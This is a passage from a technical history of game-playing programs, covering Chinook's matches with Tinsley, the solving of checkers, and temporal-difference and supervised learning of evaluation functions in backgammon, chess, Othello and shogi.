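### The matches with Tinsley

Tinsley had dominated checkers since the 1950s. The Chinook team puts his losses between 1950 and the 1992 match at five games in most of its accounts, but at three in its 2007 paper. Chinook came second to him at the 1990 US championship, which earned it the right to challenge for his title. The American and English federations refused to let a machine play for a human championship. Tinsley resigned the title so that he could play Chinook anyway, and the federations created a separate man-machine championship.

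Tinsley beat Chinook in an exhibition match in December 1990, winning one game and drawing 13. *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992) gives the matching score of 7.5–6.5, though Schaeffer's article of about 1991 gives 8.5–7.5. Chinook lost the one decisive game because of its tenth move. Tinsley wrote that he could quickly see "a clear unmistakable win" from there, but Chinook's scores did not show the danger until 34 ply later.

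The championship match took place in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and they drew 33. Schaeffer, in *Man Versus Machine*, went through all the games. These are the six that were not drawn:

| Game | Winner | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tinsley | Chinook followed a weak line from a published book, then missed a draw that a slightly longer search would have found |
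| 8 | Chinook | Tinsley tried to simplify a complicated position and chose the wrong move |
| 14 | Chinook | Tinsley made a mistake, and a 23-ply search later reached a won position in the databases |
| 18 | Tinsley | Chinook stopped responding, and the team resigned a drawn position |
| 25 | Tinsley | The opening book contained the line, but not with the moves in that order |
| 39 | Tinsley | Chinook needed a win and rejected a drawing line for an untried move it rated 0.01 of a checker better |

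At the end of game 14, several experienced masters congratulated Tinsley on a beautiful draw, not realizing that he had lost. Chinook led by a point after 16 games. Schaeffer considered Chinook's forfeit in game 18 the turning point, because Tinsley no longer had to take risks to catch up. Tinsley had bad luck too, missing a win in game 7. Chinook drew the first game only because it reached an ending in its databases, and the team later found errors in the database values that the program had relied on.

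The score shows that the two were close, but not which was stronger. If each had an even chance of winning every decisive game, one of them would still have won by 4–2 or more about 69% of the time. The team also changed the program during the match, adding knowledge about vulnerable pieces before game 13 and altering the search or the evaluation several times in the last 12 games. Schaeffer himself had "no doubt that the better player won".

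For the rematch in Boston in August 1994, Chinook ran on 16 faster processors, which let it search at least two ply deeper. It also had 12 times as much opening knowledge. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health and gave up the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995.

The six draws are too little evidence to tell whether Chinook had overtaken Tinsley. At the draw rate of the 1992 match, six in a row would happen 37% of the time. The evidence that Chinook was stronger than everyone else is much better. It drew a match with the grandmaster Don Lafferty in 1994 and beat him in 1995 with one win, no losses and 31 draws. By the time Schaeffer and Lake wrote, it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world. The team retired it in 1996.

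### When deeper search stopped paying

Chinook lost when it made moves whose harm lay far in the future, as it did in 1990, and almost never lost to a tactical combination. Its search detected the 1990 mistake only 34 ply later, while looking at least another 15 ply ahead, so avoiding the mistake would have required a search of roughly 50 ply. Even if each extra ply only doubled the work, searching 50 ply instead of 15 would take about 34 billion times as long.

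In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argued that extra search eventually stops being worth the computation and that checkers programs were close to that point. They called their evidence anecdotal. They also played versions of Chinook against each other at different search depths and reached the same view. They concluded that further improvement had to come from better knowledge, which was one reason for the work on two-for-one patterns.

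The checkers programmer Martin Fierz accepted this conclusion but doubted the statistics behind it. In a forum post titled *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) recalled that the team's matches had only 40 games each, too few for a significant result. He had repeated the experiment with his own program in much longer matches and found the same decline.

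Fierz suspected that the databases caused this decline. Once a search reaches them, the program can no longer make a losing move, so it can go wrong only in the first 10 or 20 moves of a game. Deeper search shortens that period. Two strong versions then have few chances to make a mistake, and the one that searches deeper gains little even if it judges each position better. He therefore expected no such decline in chess, where games take much longer to reach the databases.

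The databases probably made the decline in checkers steeper, but some decline seems to occur without them. Heinz's matches between versions of Fritz had already shown a decline in chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, had also argued that chess was no exception to the pattern in checkers and Othello.

### The failed attempt to tune the weights

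If a lack of knowledge limited Chinook, machine learning was an obvious remedy. In 1990 Schaeffer and his colleague Paul Lu tried to adapt Deep Thought's method, which adjusted the weights until the evaluation preferred the moves that grandmasters had played. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, none of their attempts matched the weights they had set by hand. The team later had no more success with neural networks or with genetic algorithms, which produce new sets of weights by combining and altering the most successful ones.

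A shortage of data may have contributed. The method needed grandmaster games, but about a year after the attempt Schaeffer wrote that no machine-readable collections of them existed for checkers. The failure is evidence about one team's methods and data at the time, not proof that the hand-set weights were the best possible or even that the evaluation was free of mistakes.

Tests after the 1992 match uncovered glaring errors in Chinook's code. Such errors can go unnoticed for years, because a wrong score has no effect unless minimax carries it to the root of the tree. A later error, an "and" typed in place of "or" in a rule, made Chinook lose a game to Lafferty in 1994. The team came to dislike hand tuning so much that they hoped never to do it again, and in 2001 Schaeffer and two co-authors published an experiment in learning the weights by temporal differences.

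### How the team solved checkers

By 1996 the team had shown on a small scale how they might solve checkers. They started from the last position of the game that Chinook had lost to Tinsley in 1990. Chinook proved that this position was lost, stored the result, went back one move and searched again. Eventually it proved that its tenth move had lost the game and that another move would have drawn.

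Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many to store in a database. As in alpha-beta search, a proof needs to examine only a small fraction of them, because one good reply to each of the opponent's moves is enough. The team had to prove in this way that each side could force at least a draw.

The first attempt stopped in 1997 because the problem was still too hard. When the team started again in 2001, computers took one month to rebuild the 8-piece databases, which had originally taken seven years. The team finished the 10-piece databases in 2005 and announced the solution in April 2007. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, describe how the proof worked:

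1. A managing program kept the upper part of the proof tree and chose the positions that seemed to need the least work to settle.
2. Chinook searched each of these positions, usually for about 15 seconds, to a depth of 17 to 23 ply.
3. If Chinook could not prove a result, a second program, designed for proofs, searched for another 100 seconds.
4. The manager added any result to the tree and chose new positions.

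Chinook's hand-set evaluation helped direct the search for a proof. At first the proof manager treated any score above a certain threshold as a win and any score below its negative as a loss, and built a rough proof on that assumption. It then kept raising the threshold and filling the gaps this left, until the proof relied on no estimates. A bad evaluation could therefore waste time but not make the final result wrong.

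For the proof, the program examined all seven White replies to one of Black's seven possible first moves, written 9–13. One reply led to a proven draw, and Black could at least draw after each of the other six, so 9–13 is a draw. The program then had to show that Black's other six first moves do not win, which took only one good White reply to each. After five of these replies, Black had to capture immediately, which left one position to solve in each case. After the sixth, Black had seven possible answers. This makes 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings, out of roughly 300 possible three-move sequences.

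The stored tree has about 10⁷ positions, and each required a search of about 10⁷ more, for a total of about 10¹⁴. The longest line the manager examined was 154 ply. The team kept only the top of the tree because the whole tree would have taken many tens of terabytes, and their program recomputes the rest on request. They checked their results for consistency, and others independently verified some parts.

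Checkers is "weakly solved", meaning that the result from the starting position and a strategy for achieving it are known. The program can play either side and never lose. A game is "strongly solved" when the result of every position is known, and checkers is strongly solved only for positions with 10 or fewer pieces. The proof does not necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. Tournament players choose the first three moves at random, so the 19 openings do not cover all their games.

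A program using the proof cannot lose to any human from the starting position. The Chinook of 1994 could still make mistakes, so the proof does not show whether it would have beaten Tinsley.

### Blondie24 and later programs

Around 2000 David Fogel and Kumar Chellapilla tried to build a checkers program, Blondie24, without the expert knowledge that had gone into Chinook. It used an ordinary alpha-beta search but evaluated positions with a neural network. The network took the contents of the 32 squares as input and had 5,046 adjustable weights. Its first layer had 91 units, one for every square block of the board from 3 × 3 up to 8 × 8, so that it could respond to local patterns. The designers also fed the difference in pieces directly to the output, so, like Samuel's program, Blondie24 did not have to learn that pieces are valuable.

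Fogel and Chellapilla trained their checkers program by evolution. In each generation, they made a slightly altered copy of each of 15 networks. Each of the 30 networks then played five games against randomly chosen opponents from the group, scoring 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. The 15 with the highest totals survived. Selection used only these totals, not which moves or even which games had earned the points. This used experience far less efficiently than Samuel's corrections during play, and 840 generations took about six months.

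The best network played 165 games against people on a gaming website and reached a rating of about 2045, which is expert level, below master. It also played 10 games against Chinook at its novice setting, winning two, losing four and drawing four. This was a considerable achievement for a program with so little built-in knowledge, but the network was far weaker than Chinook at full strength, which was rated 2712 on the American federation's list. Ratings from different groups of players are not strictly comparable.

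Some strong checkers programs have since adopted learned evaluations while keeping alpha-beta search and endgame databases. Jonathan Kreuzer's GuiNN Checkers uses neural networks, and Ed Gilbert's KingsRow reportedly uses weights fitted automatically to the results of games. The gain in strength is hard to measure in matches, because strong programs rarely make losing mistakes and so draw most of their games with one another.

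## Temporal-difference learning in backgammon, chess and checkers

In the early 1990s, when people still set most of the weights in the strongest chess and checkers programs by hand, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a backgammon program by having it play against itself. It learned to play almost as well as the best humans. Its learning rule was based on Samuel's but corrected the main weakness of his version. The same approach did badly in chess until programmers found ways to combine it with deep search.

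### The TD(λ) rule

Samuel's program adjusted its weights using delta, the difference between its score for a position and a later score obtained by search. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) wrote that such methods had remained poorly understood. He generalized them as TD(λ) and proved for some special cases that the predictions converge on the best possible ones.

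Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule he used for backgammon. Written out term by term, the change in the weights at step t is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹∇Y₁)

- w is the list of weights in the evaluation function.
- Yₜ is the program's prediction of the result from the position at step t, and Yₜ₊₁ is its prediction one ply later.
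- α, the learning rate, is a small number that limits how far one game can move the weights.
- ∇Yₜ, the gradient, lists how much Yₜ would change for a small increase in each weight. In a weighted sum of features, this is just the value of each feature.
- λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of an error goes back to earlier positions.

When the game ends, the program applies the rule once more, with the actual result z in place of the next prediction. The last error is therefore z minus the final prediction.

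Suppose a program predicts its chance of winning as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive positions, and then wins, which counts as 1. The errors between successive values are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6. With λ at 0.5, the correction for the first position is 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Blair (2018), in *Learning Games*, describes the same calculation as moving each prediction towards a weighted average of the later predictions and the final result. Here that average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65, which is 0.15 more than the original prediction.

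Now take one feature that has the value 1 in the first two positions and 0 in the third. If α is 0.1 and the program changes its weights only after the game, the feature's weight changes by a tenth of the sum of the first two corrections:

| λ | Correction for position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Change in the feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.60 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.025 |
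| 1 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.090 |

With λ at 0, each prediction moves only towards the next one, and the feature loses weight even though the program won. With λ at 1, every prediction moves towards the final result, regardless of the predictions in between.

Samuel's delta is closest to TD(λ) with λ = 0. He used mainly its sign, while TD(λ) also uses the size of the error and each weight's share in the prediction. Passing errors back also gives some credit to the moves that prepared a capture, which Samuel had struggled to do. The most important addition is z, the outcome of the game. Samuel's method could not correct a program that gave every position the same score. Under TD(λ), such a program still produces an error at the end of any game whose outcome differs from that score.

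Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) noted in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* that TD(λ) provably reaches near-optimal weights if the evaluation is a weighted sum and the choice of moves does not depend on the weights. This guarantee does not cover most game programs, because a program that learns by playing chooses its moves with the weights it is learning. Tesauro's program also used a neural network instead of a weighted sum, so there was no theoretical guarantee that it would learn anything.

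### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces around a track in opposite directions. Landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, and a row of occupied points can block the opponent. A player who takes all their pieces off the board before the opponent has taken off any wins a "gammon", worth double.

TD-Gammon evaluated positions with a neural network whose inputs described the board. Each unit in a hidden layer computed a weighted sum of the inputs and squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. The output units did the same with the hidden units' results to estimate the chances of the four outcomes Tesauro counted: a normal win or a gammon for either side. Because of the squeezing, the effect of one input can depend on the others, which is what Samuel had wanted from his signature tables.

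For each roll, the network scored the position after every legal move, and the program played the move with the best score for the side to move. The program played both sides this way from the first game, when the network's weights were random. Those early games could last hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit enemy pieces and avoid leaving its own exposed. It learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games.

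In the first experiments, the inputs gave only the number of pieces at each location. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played at a strong intermediate level. Its hidden units had developed weight patterns that roughly matched features a programmer might have designed. This was real progress on generating features, a problem Samuel had been unable to solve.

The self-taught network equaled Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, even though Neurogammon had the benefit of human expertise. Tesauro and Sejnowski had already trained networks on positions scored by an expert. Neurogammon instead learned from recorded expert games, with hand-designed features among its inputs, and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network, the new program far surpassed Neurogammon. Both programs then had the same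 human features, so the advantage must have come from the training. But self-play can supply any number of positions, while expert records are limited, so the comparison does not show whether the new program had better training examples or just more of them.

The strong versions of TD-Gammon all used the human features, and from version 2.0 the program also searched two ply. Its results against leading players were:

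| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Several top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

These scores are weak evidence by themselves because luck matters so much over a few dozen games. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Berliner then analyzed the games and concluded that Villa had played better.

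Expert analysis is better evidence of TD-Gammon's strength. Robertie judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's top analysts, checked dozens of games using rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. He wrote that the program's positional judgment was far better than his own, though he could still beat it in technical positions that a person can calculate. Woolsey noticed that chess computers, by contrast, were stronger at calculation than at positional judgment.

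TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece to a valuable point where the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon's rollouts favored splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. A few top players tried this successfully, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments. A program that only imitated experts would probably not have found the better move, because the experts weren't playing it.

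### Why backgammon suited the method

Deep search in backgammon takes a lot of computation. There are 21 different rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so every ply multiplies the number of positions by about 420. A neural network is slow to compute, but if evaluation takes most of the time, making it a hundred times slower reduces the search depth by less than one ply. The reduction would be much larger in chess or checkers. Rival backgammon programs could not make up for inaccurate evaluation by searching deeply, and Baxter and colleagues suspected that human players do not look far ahead either.

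The dice also help with learning. They take the program into positions it would not have chosen, while a program that plays itself at a game without chance may repeat nearly the same game and never discover the faults in its strategy. The dice also help ensure that games end. Pieces move backwards only when the opponent hits them, so even random players finish eventually and the program gets a result to learn from. In another game, two random players might move their pieces back and forth forever.

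Position values are easier to learn in backgammon than in chess. The dice make the outcome of most backgammon positions uncertain, so a position's value is a probability of winning, which usually changes only a little when one piece moves a little. With perfect play a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss. A neural network gives similar scores to similar inputs, so it fits backgammon values much better.

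Tesauro observed that the network's scores were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which should have been too inaccurate for master play. These errors largely cancel when the program compares moves, because the moves available on one roll lead to similar positions, whose scores have similar errors. He also observed that the network first learned simple rules, such as that exposed pieces are bad, which a plain weighted sum can express. Such a sum already plays backgammon better than a typical beginner. Tesauro expected the equivalent in chess to play very badly, because a piece's value depends so much on its relation to the others.

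Pollack and Blair argued in 1996 that backgammon itself, together with learning by self-play, accounted for much of TD-Gammon's success. Their program did not use temporal differences. It kept one network as champion and made a slightly altered copy as challenger. At first the challenger had to win three games out of four. If it succeeded, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's, so that a lucky win could do little damage. Although the method learned nothing from individual moves, it produced a competent player.

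Pollack and Blair's result is good evidence that backgammon is forgiving to learners. It does not show that temporal-difference learning contributed little to TD-Gammon's final strength, because they tested their players against Pubeval, a moderately good public program, while TD-Gammon competed with the best players in the world.

Temporal-difference learning could also work without dice. Ghory (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in board games*, recounts that disappointing results in chess and Go led many researchers to think the method worked only in backgammon. Others, apparently unaware of those failures, applied an improved version to Nine Men's Morris, a game without chance. Their program lost fewer than half its games against a perfect opponent, although Nine Men's Morris is a much smaller game than chess.

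### NeuroChess and the cost of a network in chess

The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun tried to bring TD-Gammon's approach to chess. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes his program NeuroChess, which had two networks. One evaluated positions, and the other predicted what the board would look like two ply later. Thrun trained the predictive network first, on 120,000 expert games.

Thrun used the model to reduce the number of examples the evaluation network needed. When a knight attacks the king and queen together, the queen's position matters but the number of weak pawns does not. An ordinary network has to see many such forks before the irrelevant features average out. From the model, Thrun estimated how a small change in each feature would affect the position two ply later, and so how it should affect the score. The evaluation network then learned both the score and its sensitivity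 to each feature.

Thrun described chess positions with 175 numbers based on features that Berliner had supplied. He did not use the raw board because small changes to it can have large effects in chess. Training games began with expert moves, and the program finished them by playing itself.

The final result of a game influenced learning less than the formula suggests. A network that scored every position as 0 would produce an error only at the final position, which is one of many in a long game. Thrun had to multiply the learning rate for final positions by 20 to keep NeuroChess from settling on this useless evaluation.

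Thrun tested NeuroChess against GNU-Chess, a free program with a conventional evaluation function, using the same two-ply search for both. NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (13%) with its predictive model and 239 (10%) without it. The counts appear to be cumulative, in which case the version with the model won about a quarter of the last 400 games and was still improving.

Comparing the programs at equal search depth favored NeuroChess, though, because its network took about a hundred times as long to compute as an efficient weighted sum. In practice, GNU-Chess would have used that time to search deeper. When GNU-Chess searched four ply and NeuroChess searched two, NeuroChess won 11 of 2,400 games.

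NeuroChess played terrible openings, often bringing its queen to the center within a few moves. In expert games, a queen in the center correlates with winning because experts put it there only when it is safe. NeuroChess learned the correlation but not that it depended on the queen's safety. More self-play fixed this but took far longer, because the program had to search for every move.

### KnightCap and TDLeaf

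Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver kept the weighted sum, which is quick to compute, and changed the learning rule to suit a program that searches. Chess positions are very hard to judge without looking ahead, so comparing the direct scores of successive positions gives a poor signal. But the score that a search returns is the score of a single position, the one at the end of the principal variation, the line in which both sides play the best moves the search can find.

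Their paper on *KnightCap*, the chess program they used, gives a small example. A three-ply search ends in eight positions with scores of 3, −9, −5, −6, 4, 2, −9 and 5, and minimax returns 4. As long as the best line stays the same, a small change in the weights can affect that result only through the position that scored 4. The program should therefore adjust the weights according to the features of that position, instead of those of the position on the board. Their method, TDLeaf(λ), works as follows:

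1. For every position in which the program had to move during the game, it searches and records the position at the end of the principal variation.
2. It evaluates each of these end positions. KnightCap converted the scores to a range from −1 to 1, so that small fluctuations would not look like large errors.
3. It subtracts each score from the next one, and for the last difference it uses the actual result of the game.
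4. It applies the TD(λ) rule to these differences, with the gradients taken at the recorded end positions.

The team set every weight in KnightCap to zero except the piece values, which were 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. They put it on a free internet chess server, where it played fast games against people and other programs. After 25 games without learning, its rating was about 1650. They then turned on TDLeaf with λ at 0.7. After 308 games and three days, the rating reached 2150, which they described as human master level.

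Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, like Samuel, had to stop their program from learning from its opponents' blunders, so they ignored rises in the score unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move.

Baxter and colleagues gave four reasons for the speed of the improvement:

- With the other weights at zero, even small changes to them altered which move the program preferred when material was equal.
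- Sensible piece values put the program close to many good sets of weights from the start.
- Players on the server prefer opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap met stronger ones as it improved.
- Real opponents steered it into positions that it misjudged and could not avoid, which it might never have reached by playing itself.

They tested two of these. When they started every weight at the value of a pawn, the rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. In another run, KnightCap began with the usual piece values but trained for 600 games against itself. It then scored 11% against the version that had trained online, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 rating points. The conclusion that self-play is inferior applies to KnightCap's setup, where a program without randomness kept repeating similar games. In *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, Smith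 (1999) used self-play to learn the values of the chess pieces with no expert knowledge, and these did at least as well in matches as the values in elementary chess books, though he had far fewer weights to learn.

KnightCap's learned weights also outperformed the team's hand-written weights by perhaps 50 to 100 rating points, a slight advantage at best, since the ratings had a standard deviation of about 50. The hand-written weights still contained useful knowledge. KnightCap reached a peak rating of 2632 when it started learning from them, compared with 2575 when it started from piece values alone, though the team called these figures very noisy. A feature such as an unstoppable pawn is worth a great deal but seldom comes up, so a program takes a long time to learn its value from play.

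Later versions of KnightCap had 5,872 adjustable values and easily beat Crafty, one of the best free chess programs, when the team limited Crafty to KnightCap's search depth. At full speed Crafty was about ten times faster, and *KnightCap* reports that faster programs that searched more deeply routinely crushed the program. The team doubted that a better evaluation could fix this, because it would have to recognize tactics without playing them out. They thought learning which moves to search would help much more.

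TDLeaf made no difference in backgammon. The team took a network already trained by ordinary TD(λ) and trained it for another 50,000 games with a two-ply search. Its results against the original stayed about even. This fits the view that the two games pose different problems for learning, although the network was already near its limit.

### Meep and learning from the whole search tree

KnightCap still depended on expert piece values and well-matched opponents. Meep, the program that Veness, Silver and colleagues described in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* in 2009, needed neither. They argued that TDLeaf wastes nearly all of a search, because it learns from only one of the many thousands or millions of positions examined. The positions it learns from also come from sensible play, while a search spends most of its time on odd positions that follow from bad moves. One wrong score among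 these can spread up the tree and change the program's choice, a weakness similar to one in Samuel's signature tables.

TreeStrap learns from every position inside the search tree. The evaluation function gives each position a direct score, and the search below it gives a better one. The program adjusts the evaluation function to move the first score towards the second. Both scores come from the same search, so an opponent's blunder on the next move cannot affect the update.

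Alpha-beta pruning complicates this because it usually establishes only a limit on a position's score. If the search has shown that a position is worth at most −7 and the formula gives it −2, the program lowers the score towards −7. A score of −9 is already within the limit, so the program doesn't change it.

Meep's evaluation was a weighted sum of 1,812 features, all chosen by people. The weights started as small random numbers, and even the value of a queen had to come from self-play. A small opening book kept the games varied. Checkmates and draws had fixed values in the search, which tied the scores to the results of games. Veness and colleagues trained versions with different methods and played about 16,000 games between them:

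| Training method | Rating |
|---|---|
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | 2157 |
| TreeStrap with plain minimax | 1807 |
| Learning only from the position at the top of each search | 1362 |
| TDLeaf | 1068 |
| No training | 250 |

The untrained version's rating was arbitrarily set at 250, so the ratings are meaningful only relative to each other. TreeStrap's lead of more than 1,000 points over TDLeaf is still very large. Alpha-beta also did better than plain minimax, even though its scores are less exact, because it let the program search deeper during training, so search improved the program's learning as well as its play.

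Meep then played about 1,000 fast games on the Internet Chess Club with each of two sets of weights. With the weights learned from self-play, its rating ranged from 1950 to 2197, which Veness and colleagues called weak master level. With the weights learned from games against Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength, its rating ranged from 2154 to 2338. Training against a strong opponent still produced better results than self-play, but Meep needed such opponents much less than KnightCap had.

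Meep may have been weaker than KnightCap, despite their ratings. KnightCap's 2150 came from the free server, and its programmers estimated that ratings on the Internet Chess Club ran 200 to 250 points higher. If that gap still held ten years later, Meep was weaker than KnightCap was after 308 games, although Meep had achieved its strength by teaching itself from random weights.

### Learned weights for Chinook

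Neither KnightCap nor Meep was among the best chess programs of its day, so they could not settle whether learned weights were good enough for a champion, which many game programmers doubted. In *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001) tested this on Chinook, which had already won a world title and whose weights had been tuned by hand for five years. They used TDLeaf to learn a new set of weights for the same program. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, because it compared learned weights with some of the best hand-set ones.

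They concluded that temporal-difference learning could compete with the best human effort, and Veness and colleagues later wrote that the learned evaluation compared favorably with the hand-tuned one. TDLeaf may have succeeded where the team's earlier attempt at tuning had failed partly because it does not need a collection of expert games, which the team had lacked in 1990.

Equal results are weaker evidence of equally good weights in checkers than in most games, because Chinook's endgame databases and the large number of draws could easily hide a modest difference between two sets of weights.

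The learning also started with considerable human help. Veness and colleagues pointed out that experts had chosen the values of a checker and a king, the most important in the evaluation, and that learning did not change them. People had also designed the features, so TDLeaf only tuned their weights.

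## Othello, shogi and Stockfish: learned evaluation inside alpha-beta search

TDLeaf set only some of Chinook's weights. Other programmers also kept alpha-beta search but had the computer learn nearly the whole evaluation. Such programs led in Othello during the 1990s and in shogi by about 2009, and the chess program Stockfish adopted a learned evaluation in 2020. In all three games the evaluation had to be fast as well as accurate.

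### Logistello's pattern tables

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc turns over any straight line of enemy discs trapped between it and another disc of its own color, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Good players try to get discs that the opponent can never turn over, such as those in the corners, and to leave the opponent few legal moves.

Michael Buro's program Logistello dominated computer Othello for several years. At first it used a handful of features with hand-set weights. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes the evaluation that replaced them, which works directly from the contents of the squares. A square can be empty, black or white, so the 3 × 3 block in a corner has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible arrangements, and a table holds a weight for each one. Other tables cover the edges, rows, columns,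 longer diagonals and 2 × 5 corner blocks. To evaluate a position, the program looks up 46 entries and adds them to a weight for whether the number of empty squares is odd or even.

The tables resemble Samuel's signature tables, except that their inputs are squares instead of hand-designed features. The tables for rows, columns and diagonals could approximate mobility, so Buro did not have to define it, and he dropped the separate mobility features from the final version. He still chose the shapes of the patterns himself, after many experiments, so the invention of features was only partly automated.

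### Fitting a million weights together

Logistello used a separate set of weights for each of 13 stages of the game, about 1.2 million weights in all. It generated several million training positions by playing itself, and the weights were trained to match a score for each position. Near the end of the game, a search could find the exact result. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) explains that the scores for earlier positions came from searches that used the evaluation already learned for later stages.

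Buro's procedure then chose the weights that minimized the total squared error,

E = Σ (rᵢ − e(pᵢ))²

where rᵢ is the score of training position i and e(pᵢ) is the program's evaluation of it.

Fitting all the weights at once is important because the patterns overlap. Each corner square belongs to six of them. Suppose owning a corner is worth 12 points. If the program filled in each table separately, all six might credit the owner with about 12 points, or 72 in total. Fitting the tables together should instead produce weights that add up to about 12. An earlier version of Logistello estimated the entries separately and then weighted each pattern as a whole, which only partly corrected the overcounting. Samuel had also calculated each entry in his signature tables from its own counts.

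Buro compared the two versions in 140-game tournaments. At equal search depth, the earlier version won only 26 to 35% of the time. When the new version searched six ply or more, the earlier one needed about two extra ply to match it, which would have required a machine roughly ten times as fast. Both versions used the same patterns and training positions, so this is good evidence that the improvement came from the fitting.

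### Learned pruning and the match with Murakami

Buro also used the computer to work out which lines Logistello could safely skip. A shallow search usually gives a score close to that of a deeper one, so he fitted a formula that predicts the deep score from the shallow one:

deep score = a × shallow score + b + error

The fit also gives the typical size of the error, σ. ProbCut, Buro's first version of this method, searched a position to four ply before searching it to eight. It skipped the deeper search if the predicted score was at least 1.5σ below alpha or above beta. For example, if σ is 4 and beta is 10, it skips the deeper search when the prediction is 16 or more. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the prediction is exactly 16, the deeper search would return a score below 10 about 7% of the time.

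The version with ProbCut won 74% of 70 games against full-width search. A later version, which could prune at several depths, won about 80% when both sides had equal time and played as well as full-width search with a twenty-fifth of the time. Like the early selective chess programs, Logistello could now discard a good move, but Buro could measure the risk and adjust it.

In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Logistello played six games in Princeton against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, an English teacher from Tokyo. Each side had two hours per game. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC, searched about 160,000 positions a second and won all six games. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997) gives the scores of the first three as 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26.

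Logistello's six straight wins over Murakami are stronger evidence of superiority than Deep Blue's one-point margin over Kasparov, since a player who is no better than the opponent has at most a 1 in 64 chance of winning six games in a row. Murakami also had a better chance to prepare than Kasparov did. According to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, hundreds of Logistello's games were available to study, and Buro had published all of the program's methods.

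Part of Logistello's strength came from exact search. By 2000 the fastest programs could determine the result within minutes once about 26 moves remained, so the learned evaluation had to guide only about the first 34 of the game's 60 moves.

### How Bonanza learned from professional games

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can drop pieces they have captured back on the board as their own. As a result, there are more legal moves than in chess and games last longer. Pieces never leave play for good, so programmers cannot use endgame databases. Material also matters less than in chess, especially near the end of the game, so a shogi program depends more on the rest of its evaluation.

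Kunihito Hoki began developing the shogi program Bonanza in 2004, and it won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2006. Bonanza had learned more than 10,000 weights from about 60,000 recorded games. In *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006), Hoki wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the first practical method for learning the evaluation in chess or a similar game.

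Like Deep Thought's tuning program, Hoki's method compared the expert's move with the alternatives after a search. In the later version that he described with Tomoyuki Kaneko, the main quantity to minimize is

J = Σ T(s(expert's move) − s(alternative)), where T(x) = 1/(1 + e^(ax))

Here s is the score that a move receives from the search, and the sum covers every alternative in every training position. Hoki and Kaneko set a to 0.0273, on a scale where a pawn was worth about 120 points. T then has these values:

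| Score of the expert's move compared with the alternative | T |
|---|---|
| 300 points higher | 0.0003 |
| 100 points higher | 0.06 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 100 points lower | 0.94 |
| 300 points lower | 0.9997 |

J is therefore roughly the number of alternatives that the program rates above the experts' moves. J changes smoothly with the weights, whereas a plain count would not change after a small adjustment and so could not show whether the adjustment was in the right direction. Suppose the expert's move scores 20 points below an alternative, which gives a T of 0.633. If a small change in one weight adds a point to the expert's move alone, T falls to 0.627. T is almost flat when the scores are far apart, so the learning concentrates on close decisions.

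The learning repeats three steps:

1. After every legal move in every training position, the program searches one ply, plus captures, and records the position at the end of the best line.
2. From the features of those end positions, it calculates whether raising each weight would increase or reduce J.
3. It changes each weight by one unit in the direction that reduces J. It repeats steps 2 and 3 32 times before searching again.

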